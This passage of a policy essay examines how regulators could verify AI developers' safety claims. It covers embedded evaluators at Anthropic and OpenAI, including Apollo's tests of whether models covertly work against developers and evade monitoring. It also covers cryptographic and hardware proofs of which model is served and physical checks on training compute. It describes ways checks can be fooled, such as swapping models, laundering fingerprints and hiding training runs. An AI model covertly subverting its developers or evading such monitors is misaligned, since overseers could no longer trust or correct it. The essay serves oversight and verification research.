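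A regulator with confidential access could address much of this. Its staff could read all 100 pages without any rival seeing them, check whether METR's conclusions followed from the evidence, and publish a ruling on whether each redaction protected a real secret. thezvi endorses a more forceful version in which the US Congress would subpoena the company.

The regulator might not reach a firmer conclusion than METR did. Infobae reports that METR's researchers and Anthropic's were both unsure how to interpret the hidden data, and officials who arrived later with less expertise are unlikely to find it easier. They would also need the underlying data, because if they read only the report, they would inherit any mistake in what Anthropic had supplied to METR. Each additional reader also adds to the risk of a leak. The companies already worry that evaluators will take secrets to a rival, and officials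 who change jobs could do the same.

How much confidential access would settle also depends on who has to act on the evidence. It would settle most of the argument for a regulator deciding whether Anthropic must tighten its security, because the regulator can act on evidence that only it has seen, much as a tax inspector does. MPs deciding whether the country should try to slow AI development would gain little from it, since they would still have to vote largely on trust, although they would be trusting a public body as well as a private one.

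### Anthropic's resident assessors

On 15 October, while METR was still working on acceleration, Anthropic announced a separate, longer-lasting arrangement. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (the design of the network). Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may dispute these in public without revealing the redacted material.

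These terms were negotiated. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted considerable control over what outside reviewers could publish. The day before the announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and access limits. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues working on the same risks.

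Only METR has terms this good. Anthropic is creating three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review. Evaluators in the middle tier see less than METR but can publish without approval.

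Anthropic compares METR to the examiners whom regulators station permanently in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that large banks get whole teams of examiners and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". A security vendor's opinion is not strong evidence, but the Hugging Face inquiry supports his point about the volume of material. A more basic difference is that a bank does not choose its examiners.

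### OpenAI's four assessors

On 12 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that his company would match Anthropic's offer and give independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The table draws on OpenAI's announcement and the assessors' statements, as quoted or summarised in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

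| Assessor | What it will examine | Access | Duration and publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, training data and records, monitoring systems, approved staff | Six people for four months; two public reports, subject to redaction |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a wider test of monitoring is still under discussion | Versions of the model saved during that run, with its training, test and monitoring records | METR sets its own priorities within the run |
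| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, test results, safety case documents, approved researchers | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal activity of models during training | Internal models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

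Goodfire's work looks closer to technical help than to verification, since it will mostly inform OpenAI about its own models. Apollo Research's work comes closest to checking the company's word. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had proposed building such assessments around verifying or falsifying developers' safety claims, and Apollo will test four such claims at OpenAI: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

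The claim about internal use is a completeness claim, so Apollo would need the records of every internal deployment to confirm it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, particular models and particular periods. Apollo could therefore conclude, at best, that it found no attempt among those models in those periods. That conclusion would be accurate, but a hurried reader might mistake it for the broader claim.

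Critics mainly complain that this is not what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the scopes were very narrow, that only two of the four assessors seemed really able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, recalled watching outside auditors haggle with the company over small improvements in access and asking colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objects that the company approves many of the assessors' staff and gives each organisation different terms. thezvi points out that none of the four projects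 checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies.

OpenAI replies that no standard for embedded assessments exists yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. The first point is true but weak, because Altman had set a standard himself and by November OpenAI could read Anthropic's terms with METR. The promise to deepen the relationships deserves more credit, because Transluce's second period is due to include access to more models and to information about how test results affect release decisions. Nathan Calvin of Encode thinks METR's project is extremely narrow but considers the collaborations a reasonable first step. It should be clear by the spring of 2027 whether OpenAI has widened the terms.

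I worry more about what the rules about staff would discourage than about what they forbid, because an inspector's best source is often someone nobody thought to put on the list.

Suppose an engineer who is not on the list knows that somebody switched off a monitor for a week. If she approaches Apollo, it has to bring in OpenAI before they can have a substantive conversation. She may well decide to keep quiet, because OpenAI would learn who she is before she could explain what she knows. If she does talk, Apollo cannot publish anything based on the conversation unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

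The attestation rule has some merit, since office gossip is often wrong and a formal statement makes the company answerable for its accuracy. Apollo may also report that OpenAI declined to attest, and OpenAI has agreed not to demand redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. But the rule works only if the assessor can obtain the records that would prove the engineer right. Internal messages are especially useful because people wrote them without expecting an inspector to read them.

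### Terms an inspection needs

An inspection counts as verification only if its result would probably have been different had the claim been false. A little arithmetic shows how quickly bad terms destroy this property. Suppose a regulator thinks a claim equally likely to be true or false, and that a true claim always produces a clean report. Let *c* be the chance of a clean report when the claim is false. After a clean report, the probability that the claim is true is

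1 / (1 + *c*).

If a team can look anywhere and would find the problem eight times in ten, *c* is 0.2, and a clean report raises the regulator's confidence that there is no problem from 50% to 83%. If the company can steer the same team away from the problem half the time, *c* rises to 0.6 and a clean report raises confidence only to about 63%. If the company can also suppress any bad finding and present the result as clean, *c* is 1 and a clean report leaves confidence at 50%, however able the inspectors were.

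The company and the verifier can agree on the claim, but the verifier should then choose which models, dates and records to examine, because the company knows where problems are likely to be and could steer the verifier away from them. OpenAI's choice of its largest training run for METR was better than picking any run it liked, because size is an objective criterion, but the worst behaviour may have occurred in a smaller run. Companies will reasonably fear an endless search through their files. A precise claim limits the search, and the verifier can be required to explain why each request is relevant to the claim.

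Interviews should be private, and the verifier should choose whom to interview from a full list of staff. Choosing some of them at random also protects people with something to report. If an assessor interviews 40 employees and one of them reports that a monitor was disabled, the company cannot easily work out who it was. Confidentiality agreements can protect trade secrets in interviews without letting the company decide who takes part.

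The verifier also needs the right to publish its conclusions without the company's approval. A favourable review from Anthropic's lowest tier is weak evidence, even if SecureBio is entirely honest, because the public might never have seen an unfavourable one. The company can keep the right to remove real secrets from the evidence, as long as it cannot change the conclusions.

Finally, the verifier should disclose what it did not see: the requests the company refused, the staff it could not interview, the passages the company removed, and whether any conclusion depends on them. This places little burden on the company and makes the other compromises easier to judge. METR was allowed to disclose this for its assessment at Anthropic, but not for the summer's monitoring exercise at OpenAI.

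## Cryptographic and hardware proofs about a model

An inspector inside a company still has to take some things on trust, including that the model on the company's servers is the one evaluators tested. A regulator with a copy of the weights could check this, but developers are unlikely to hand them over, since anyone who copies the weights has the product. The regulator also needs to keep its test questions secret, because a developer that sees them can train its next model on them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) calls this the mutual privacy problem and considers ways to solve it with cryptography and special hardware.

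Suppose a regulator tests model A in March and accepts the developer's claim that it does not help novices make biological weapons. In June the company sells a service under the same name that runs model B, which might be a smaller model, a compressed copy of A, or A after further training. The company may have switched models for reasons unrelated to safety. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) describes a host that saves money by answering with a weaker model than the customer asked for. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, adds that a host could also skip layers, shorten reasoning or reuse answers, and that customers cannot detect such swaps from the text alone if they are rare enough.

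### A fingerprint of the weights

The simplest tool is a cryptographic commitment, which relies on a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any size into a short number, typically 64 characters long. Changing a single weight in a model's file produces a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash, and nobody can work out the weights from the hash.

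In March, the regulator's inspector watches the developer's machine hash model A's file and load the same file for the test. She keeps a copy of the 64-character hash. In June, she hashes the file on the public server. If the two hashes differ, the file on the server is not the one she saw tested.

The regulator has to take little of the mathematics on trust, because banks and governments already rely on the same hash functions. The weak point is the visit in June, when a developer could keep A's file on one machine for inspectors and serve B from all the others. The hash would not reveal which file the developer was using to answer customers. A hash also cannot distinguish a trivial change from a serious one. Retraining the model to help poisoners changes the hash, but so does saving the same weights in another format. The regulator would need a rule about which changes require a new test.

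### A statement signed by the chip

Some chips have a secure area, or enclave, designed so that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter its contents. The maker gives each chip a secret signing key. When a program starts in the enclave, the chip hashes the program and uses the key to sign a statement containing the hash. This process is called attestation. Anyone can check the signature against the maker's public records.

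In the example, the developer writes a short program that loads a weights file, stops if the file's hash doesn't match model A's, and otherwise answers questions. The regulator reads the program beforehand and records its hash. In June the regulator connects to the service as an ordinary customer would and asks for a signed statement. If the developer has loaded B, the program stops. If the developer has altered the program to accept B, the program's hash changes, and the regulator sees the mismatch.

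The regulator must send the chip a fresh random number to include in its statement, or the developer could replay an old one. The statement must also contain a public key whose private key exists only inside the secure area, and the regulator must encrypt its questions with that public key. Otherwise the developer could get the statement from a machine running model A and pass the questions to a machine running model B.

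Attestation requires the regulator to trust the chip maker, which Song says includes trusting its master keys, its built-in software, and the chip's resistance to side channels (leaks through things like timing or power use). Researchers have broken several generations of secure hardware, and an attacker who extracts a signing key can sign false statements that look genuine. Attacks are easier for someone with physical access to the chip. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the protections of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, are not meant to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. That may be acceptable to a customer who rents the chip from a cloud company with no reason to attack its own machines, but it is less reassuring to a regulator, because the company being checked may own the chips and have a great deal to gain from attacking them. Attestation also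 depends on the developer using suitable chips, and Song says that it does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium.

Secure hardware looks more useful for the test in March, when the developer and the regulator both want protection. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells computing in enclaves, describes a "verifiable clean room" in which the auditor supplies the questions and the code to run them, and the developer supplies the weights. The test runs inside the enclave, the weights never leave it, and the auditor receives only the results and proof of what ran. Tinfoil worked on this with Alejandro Tlaie Boria of Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels. The developer still has to read the auditor's code, because it could copy the weights into the results, but does not have to see the questions. Tinfoil has a product to sell, but developers also have reasons to want such hardware. Anthropic's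 *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents a similar approach as a way to protect its weights and its users' data.

### A proof that hides the weights

A developer can use a zero-knowledge proof to prove that it did a computation correctly without revealing anything else about it. The regulator can check the proof without trusting the chip maker. Such proofs are possible because checking a calculation can take far less work than doing it.

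Running a language model consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers. Suppose a server claims that multiplying table *X* by table *Y* gives table *Z*, and each table has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Repeating the calculation in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. A checker can instead choose a random list of 1,000 numbers, *r*, and test whether

*X*(*Yr*) = *Zr*,

which takes three million. If *Z* is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ, provided that the random numbers come from a large enough range.

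A proof about a whole model uses more elaborate versions of the same idea. In outline, it works like this:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to model A's weights.
2. After the model answers a prompt, the developer's software records every intermediate number between the prompt and the reply.
3. The software encodes this record so that one false entry causes errors throughout the encoding, and commits to the result.
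4. A hash of that commitment selects the places to check, so the developer cannot choose them.
5. The proof contains what a verifier needs to check those places, masked with random numbers to hide the weights.

If a false record would show errors in half of the places that could be checked, the chance that 100 random checks would miss every error is 1 in 2^100, or about 1 in 10^30.

Each reply in June would come with a proof that the model the developer committed to in March produces that reply from that prompt. A developer serving B could make such a proof only where A would have given the same reply. The regulator has to trust the mathematics, the checking software and its own test in March, and be sure that the commitment belongs to the model it tested. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKS* (2024) showed how to establish that link without an inspector, by proving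 the test results and tying them to a hash of the weights. Anyone can then check later replies against that hash. The paper demonstrated the method only on small models.

### FlashProve and its competitors

For years these proofs were far too slow for large models. *TopLoc* (2025) estimated that an earlier method would take about 23 days to prove a reply of 2,000 tokens and another 18 days to check it. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) described proofs that stay the same size however large the model is. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) estimated that a full proof still took hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of weights, and proposed checking samples of the computation instead.

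On 2 November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that its Frontier Red Team built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it partly as a tool for verifying compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. The team tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), citing Anthropic's technical report, states that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model. At FlashProve's measured speed, proving 1,000 tokens would take about nine seconds.

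In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) describes a competing system from the company MoonMath.ai. The figures below come from Solberg, Infobae and Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick: 400 billion weights, about 17 billion of them used for each token | Qwen2.5-32B: 32 billion weights |
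| Longest text proved | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens a second | About 44 tokens a second |
| Proving time compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of a proof | 18.78 MB for 1,024 tokens | 134.8 MiB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check it | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads | 19 seconds on one processor core |
| What a proof covers | One token by default; optionally every token, by a looser rule | Every token, any random choice between tokens, and where the reply stops |
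| Are the weights hidden? | Yes, but not the architecture | No; about 20,000 proofs would reveal them |

The two overheads have different baselines, so they do not show that Sable is more efficient. Both builders measured their own systems, though both have published their code. A third company, Attestable, reports 53 to 77 tokens a second on another model but has not published its code.

The row on hidden weights matters most to a regulator, because a developer of a closed model would not accept Sable in its present form. Such a developer might also object to FlashProve, since it reveals the model's architecture, which Anthropic withholds even from the METR staff working inside the company.

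An overhead of 72 to 94 times rules out proving every reply, but a regulator would need only a sample. If B answers 1% of requests, 300 random replies have a 95% chance of including at least one from B. FlashProve could prove 300 windows of 1,024 tokens in about 47 minutes on one H100. The regulator should either collect the replies itself, posing as a customer, or have the developer commit to all its replies before the regulator draws the sample. Otherwise, a developer serving B could run the chosen prompts through A and hand over those replies.

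The mathematics also protects the regulator only if the software implements it correctly. FlashProve's team proved the protocol's main security properties in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Help Net Security reports that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. The fast checking program has no formal guarantee, although it agreed with the slower Lean checker on every test proof.

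### The model in the proof and the model in use

The sample of 300 faces a harder problem, because FlashProve and Sable prove calculations in whole numbers, while companies mostly run their models in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds as it goes. Adding the same numbers in a different order can therefore change the last digit. This rarely matters, but when two candidate tokens are almost tied, it can change which one is chosen, and every later token may then be different. A proof needs one exact answer, so both systems replace the original model with a whole-number version that behaves slightly differently.

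Solberg reports that FlashProve's version preferred a different next token from the ordinary model at 6.8% of positions in one set of text and 9.4% in another. If a developer honestly served model A in the usual way and the regulator checked one token from each of 300 replies, about 20 to 28 checks would fail at those rates, so a failed check would be poor evidence of a swap. Checking whole replies would be even less reliable, because at a disagreement rate of 6.8%, a 100-token reply would match throughout less than one time in a thousand. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 stored replies from ordinary software matched FlashProve's version at every position.

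The developer could solve this by serving the whole-number version to the public. Solberg built software that does so for Sable. It produced text as fast as a common 8-bit version of the model when handling one request, and at 79% of that version's speed when handling 32 at once. The whole-number version is a little less capable. For two of the three models tested, it scored 1.4 to 1.6 percentage points lower than the original on a broad exam. A company might accept that loss in a product that needs a licence, but probably not across its whole business.

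Otherwise the verifier has to tolerate small differences, and the more it tolerates, the more easily a model similar to A can pass as A. FlashProve has an optional rule that allows some departures from the top choice. Song's design goes further and checks ordinary floating-point calculations directly, on a random sample of the work. A developer could make repeated attempts in the hope of a lucky sample, so Song allows for 2^64 of them. If half the work is bad, each check has an even chance of finding it, and 105 checks bring the overall chance of success down to

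2^64 × 2^−105 = 2^−41.

This is very strong protection against a wholesale swap. But Song acknowledges that on the default settings, a developer could skip just under half the computation on every reply and still pass. Stricter settings need more checks, which take more computation. The most complete proofs so far are for a model with only 0.6 billion weights, so Song's design is further from use than FlashProve.

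### Rerunning a sample

A verifier that can run model A can use a method that takes less computation. *TopLoc* has the server save a short fingerprint of the model's internal activity as it writes each reply. The verifier later runs the same prompt and reply through A and compares the fingerprints, ignoring differences small enough to come from rounding. In tests reported in the conference version, *TOPLOC*, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms. It stored 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, and checking a reply was much faster than generating it. MATS, a research training programme, lists a related method called DiFR, which can detect a model compressed to 4 bits from two tokens of output. Given one sample from the uncompressed model and one from the compressed model, it ranks the latter as more suspicious more than 999 times in 1,000.

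Song objects that these checks require the weights, the full prompt and the random seed that the server used, none of which the customer of a closed model has. The public therefore can't run them, but a regulator could, either on a machine in the developer's building that holds A's committed weights or in a clean room of the kind Tinfoil describes. The regulator would then rely on an inspector or a chip maker, and could check every reply in its sample the same day.

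A developer could also cheat by writing the reply with B and then running A over the finished text to get a valid fingerprint. Song calls this "laundering". To catch it, the verifier must also check that A would plausibly have chosen those words. Passing the fingerprint check is therefore strong evidence against careless or cost-saving substitution, but weaker evidence against substitution by a company that has studied the method.

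### The rest of the service

Even a perfect proof about a model's weights would cover only part of what customers use. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* describes the system card for Anthropic's Fable, published in June 2026, under which the model's performance would be quietly degraded if a separate classifier detected that someone was using it for frontier AI development. A regulator with proof of Fable's weights alone would not know when this had happened. Such a proof could also fail to reveal a missing safeguard. The weights could have passed every check described here while Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for its contractors.

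The commitment should therefore also cover the filters, the company's standing instructions to the model and the software that connects them. Song includes hidden instructions in the commitment for this reason, and a program running under attestation can include the filters. Solberg points out that if the company cut a reply short, FlashProve would also accept it as a shorter reply.

A valid proof shows that a particular computation ran on particular inputs. If the March test was too easy, the proof can confirm that the public is using the model that was tested, but that model will still have been badly tested. The proof also wouldn't reveal a more dangerous model C that the developer runs only for its own staff, because nobody would have asked for a proof about C. To look for C, a verifier would have to account for the company's computing hardware, which is also where most proposals for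 proofs about training begin.

### What a regulator could require now

Commitments are ready to use. A machine that reads a gigabyte a second could hash a 200-gigabyte model in under four minutes, and the hash would reveal nothing of value. A regulator could require developers to file a hash for every model that outsiders test and every version that goes on sale, with separate hashes for filters and instructions. Filed hashes, checked against the files on the company's servers, would have shown whether the public GPT-6.2 Astra had the same weights as the version AISI tested and whether its safeguards had changed. They would not have confirmed OpenAI's statement that the safeguards had become stricter. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* goes further and proposes that developers send at least one independent body a commitment for every version saved during training.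 That seems worth the small effort, because a developer cannot later create an honest record of a model it has since altered.

An unchecked hash is only another claim by the developer, so the regulator would also need the power to send someone to compare the hash with the running system. The regulator could also have a few hundred randomly chosen replies rerun each month. Neither measure needs new research, but the reruns would require the developer to save fingerprints and random seeds, which it may not do now.

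Regulators can reasonably require attestation for tests in a clean room, where the developer also benefits and the regulator can choose the machine. For the public service, attestation would catch mistakes, intruders and casual substitution of the model. But an owner with laboratory equipment might be able to defeat it, so a regulator that suspects deliberate fraud should not let attestation replace visits.

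*AViD Workshop 2026*, an account of a research meeting, says that proving which version of a model is running looks technically tractable with current methods and commercially useful, since developers also want to know whether an insider has tampered with their models. This view is fair for hashes and attestation but too optimistic for zero-knowledge proofs of a leading commercial service, at least as FlashProve stood in November 2026. FlashProve handles texts of up to 1,024 tokens and does not check random sampling. Ticong notes that Anthropic labels the code an unmaintained research artefact and has announced no plan to use it in its commercial products.

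A sensible next step would be a trial in which one developer serves a whole-number model to a small group of customers and a regulator demands proofs of replies it has collected itself. If the developer, acting honestly, almost never failed to prove a reply, a licence could require a few hundred proofs a month, which would take perhaps an hour on one GPU.

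## Chips, power and data centres as evidence of training

A developer that secretly trains a second, more dangerous model can keep it out of every document, test and proof it gives a regulator, but the developer still needs chips, data centres and electricity to train it. This physical evidence can help check that a training run was no larger than the developer says, that it took place at a stated site, that a company or country is keeping to a promised pause, and that no undeclared run exists. It can't show what a model can do, because a power meter gives the same reading whatever subject the model is learning.

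### The moratorium debate

On 29 January 2026 Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked the government to seek an international moratorium on superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than any person. He argued that countries had reached agreements in equally turbulent times, citing a nuclear treaty of the 1980s and the Chemical Weapons Convention (Hansard, 2026). Baroness Foster of Aghadrumsee wanted a moratorium "with verifiable commitments from all major AI-developing nations", but didn't say how anyone would verify them.

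Lord Tarassenko, who had consulted colleagues at AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, thought a moratorium would be "unenforceable". Lord Markham said that North Korea had built nuclear weapons even though they require enriched uranium and huge plants that other countries can observe. Superintelligent AI, he said, would take fewer resources and be much easier to hide. He feared that a one-sided moratorium would let North Korea or al-Qaeda develop it first. Baroness Neville-Jones liked the idea of a moratorium but thought it impossible in the short term, because the United States would not regulate AI under President Trump. Hansard's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) records a similar worry from three days earlier, when Viscount Camrose said that AI research could happen "in effect, anywhere" and that regulation would therefore have to be global.

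Better physical evidence is relevant to Lord Markham's claim that nobody would notice if a country cheated. It would not persuade President Trump to sign anything, or ensure that a country that cheated was punished.

The minister, Baroness Lloyd, described AISI's work and its role in an international network on AI evaluation, and argued that being competitive in AI would keep Britain safest. She did not say whether anyone could check or enforce a moratorium. Hersey (2026), in *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*, read her answer as dismissing the proposal.

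In September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a private member's bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, to ban superintelligence and to monitor and restrict its "precursors". Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes the bill's definition of superintelligence, which depends on whether a system could seriously damage national security by neutralising or circumventing human authorities. An inspector could not measure that capability in a data centre, so enforcing such a ban with physical evidence requires a proxy, usually training compute.

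### A run of 10^26 operations

Suppose a moratorium banned training runs above 10^26 FLOP, the figure in California's SB 53. A typical AI chip can do about 10^15 operations a second at full speed, but in training it spends much of its time waiting for data, so 40% of that is a reasonable average. In 90 days, one chip would do

10^15 × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3.1 × 10^21 operations,

and the whole run would need about 32,000 chips. If each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws between 1 and 1.5 kilowatts, the site needs 32 to 48 megawatts day and night. At $30,000 a chip, the chips alone would cost nearly $1 billion.

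Lord Markham was therefore wrong about al-Qaeda, at least for models near today's frontier. A government could afford the training run, though, and could make it less conspicuous by using fewer chips. By the same formula, it would need only 16,000 chips if it trained for 180 days, or 4,000 if those chips were four times as fast.

Better training methods could also take a dangerous model outside the moratorium. If researchers found a way to train an equally capable model with a third of the operations, a run of 10^26 FLOP would fall to about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Even with perfect inspections, the model would then be legal unless someone had lowered the limit in time.

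### What a site reveals from outside

Satellites can photograph a data centre and its power supply during construction. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that such images can distinguish an AI data centre from any other kind. Even telling a data centre from other industrial buildings may be difficult, although the cooling equipment is a clue. There are tens of thousands of data centres worldwide, and probably only a small fraction contain AI chips. They think a search for secret sites might work if only sites with more than 50,000 chips were of concern, but the training run calculated above needs fewer.

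Meters inside the site give an inspector more information, but a determined cheat can make the readings misleading. Scher and Thiergart suppose that chips average 40% utilisation in training and 20% in inference (answering users). A government could disguise training as inference by slowing it to 20% utilisation, but would then need twice as many chips or twice as long. That is a small burden for a state that badly wants the model.

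Scher and Thiergart's remedy is to let inspectors see the code once. The inspectors record the pattern of power use and network traffic while the chips do approved work, and ask to see the code again only if the pattern changes. Someone trying to cheat would then have a much narrower range of patterns to imitate. Scher and Thiergart think the method could be ready in under two years, though nobody knows how much the pattern varies in normal use.

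Splitting a training run between sites makes it harder to spot. If it were split between ten, each would need only about 3,200 chips and 3 to 5 megawatts. Researchers have shown that separate groups of chips can train copies of a model and combine the changes only occasionally. For a model with 150 million weights, combining them every 500 training steps worked about as well as ordinary training. For one with 1.1 billion, the results were somewhat worse even when the changes were combined every 125 steps. Frontier models are hundreds of times larger, so these experiments are weak evidence that anyone could train one this way. A treaty meant to last would still have to assume that somebody will learn how.

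A large company has the easier option of hiding the run among its ordinary business. If it has 500,000 chips, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 6.4% of them for 90 days. Someone reading the electricity meter could easily mistake the run's power use for a seasonal rise in ordinary demand.

### Re-running parts of a declared run

If a developer admits to a training run, a verifier can check the training itself. Yonadav Shavit proposed a scheme for this in 2023, and later proposals build on it. As Scher and Thiergart describe it, the developer saves snapshots of the weights during training, together with the data, settings and random seed needed to get from each snapshot to the next. The verifier picks a few of the intervals between snapshots, repeats the training for each one from its starting snapshot, and compares the result with the snapshot at the end. If the two match closely, the developer probably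 did that part of the run as described.

Sampling greatly reduces the computing needed to check a training run by re-running it. Suppose a developer divides a run of 10^26 FLOP into 10,000 equal intervals and falsifies 5% of them. A random sample of 60 intervals would have about a 95% chance of including at least one falsified interval. Re-running the sample would take 0.6% of the original computing, or about 190 chips for 90 days.

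A verified record would show which data and methods the developer used, as well as the size of the run, so it could support most of the claims about how a model was built that a regulator might want to check. But the record contains the weights and the company's best ideas, so the re-running to check it has to happen in a data centre that both sides trust and that reports only whether the record matches.

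A dishonest developer might forge snapshots that pass the check even though it never did the training. Researchers have proposed further tests to catch forgeries, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) still lists the problem as unsolved. Scher and Thiergart estimate that companies could start keeping the records within a year and that re-running would take one to five years to develop. Much of the difficulty lies in the trusted data centre, because each rival state would need to be sure that nobody had tampered with the chips in it.

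An honest record of one training run also doesn't show whether the developer did a second run on other chips. To check, the verifier can add up all the work it has verified and compare the total with what the developer's chips could have done. Scher and Thiergart, like Baker and colleagues, call this *compute accounting*. The comparison is difficult because chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a run that the developer accurately declares as 10^25 FLOP may have used 1.5 × 10^25 on the chips. A developer whose chips repeated nothing could claim the same overhead and use a third of their work for something else.

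The same percentage of unexplained computing work matters more at a company with more chips. If a verifier can't account for 10% of the work done by 32,000 chips, that 10% would take 900 days to add up to 10^26 FLOP. With 500,000 chips, it could take only 58 days. The companies most likely to train dangerous models therefore need to provide the most precise accounts.

Proofs from systems like FlashProve might eventually help with these accounts by showing that some of a company's declared inference came from the model it named, but they do not cover training.

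### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues aimed to combine such methods so that the failure of one would not ruin the whole system. Their RAND working paper, which had not been peer reviewed, divides the problem into four questions. Did the developer train and run its models as it declared? Do those models comply with the rules? Are the chips the verifier knows about being used for anything else? Are there chips it doesn't know about? The system is only about as good as its weakest answer, because a cheat would exploit whichever question the verifier was worst at answering.

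The paper then describes six layers, each of which could in principle answer all four questions. It covers only activity that uses thousands of advanced chips for months. The development times in the table are Scher and Thiergart's estimates from late 2024 for the closest equivalents.

| Layer | How it works | What a developer might still hide | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of their work, or refuse work that breaks the rules | Anything, if the owner or manufacturer defeats the security | 2 to 5 years, including time to replace older chips |
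| Network taps | Separate devices sample the data passing between chips and look for conflicts with the declared work | Work on chips that have no taps, or traffic made to resemble declared work | 1 to 3 years for add-on devices in tamper-proof cases |
| Power and other physical sensors | Readings show how hard the chips worked, and the verifier re-runs part of the declared work | Runs small enough to fit within the margin of error, or forged records | Under 2 years for the sensors; 1 to 5 for re-running |
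| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Projects with a few loyal staff | Available now |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare their answers | Whatever staff can lie about convincingly | Available now |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Hard to know, and outsiders can't easily check the findings | Available now |

The estimates assume that somebody does the work, so the passing of two years doesn't by itself bring any of these devices closer.

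Chips with built-in security would give the clearest view of what a developer was doing, but they would also be the hardest to trust. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and its rival AMD's security technologies. If the security features in existing chips prove inadequate, the chips may need replacing. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million chips, roughly the number Nvidia shipped to data centres in 2023, would cost $120 billion. Such hardware has been used to run confidential safety tests in a pilot involving AISI, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. But Anthropic took part willingly, so the pilot did not show how well the hardware would withstand an owner trying to defeat it.

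Taps and sensors avoid some of this, since engineers can add them to existing chips and design them for security alone. But they raise a new concern, because the company under inspection has to be sure that the devices aren't being used to spy on it. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on a simple, public design and take apart a random sample of the devices.

The six layers' chances of missing a secret data centre can't simply be multiplied together, because their failures wouldn't be independent. If they were, and each layer had an even chance of missing the site, all six would miss it only one time in 64. But taps and meters are useless at a site nobody has found. Chips that refuse forbidden work would still be a safeguard there, but Baker and colleagues concede that this layer is only partly separate from the others, because someone first has to find the chip factories,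 and perhaps the older chips, by other means.

Regulators would therefore have to find unknown chips mostly through informants and the supply chain, and the supply chain is the more promising of the two. Scher and Thiergart report that fewer than 20 facilities make the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could register each chip at the factory and randomly check where it went. It would be harder to trace the millions of chips already in use, which no central body has tracked.

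### Limits on bandwidth between chips

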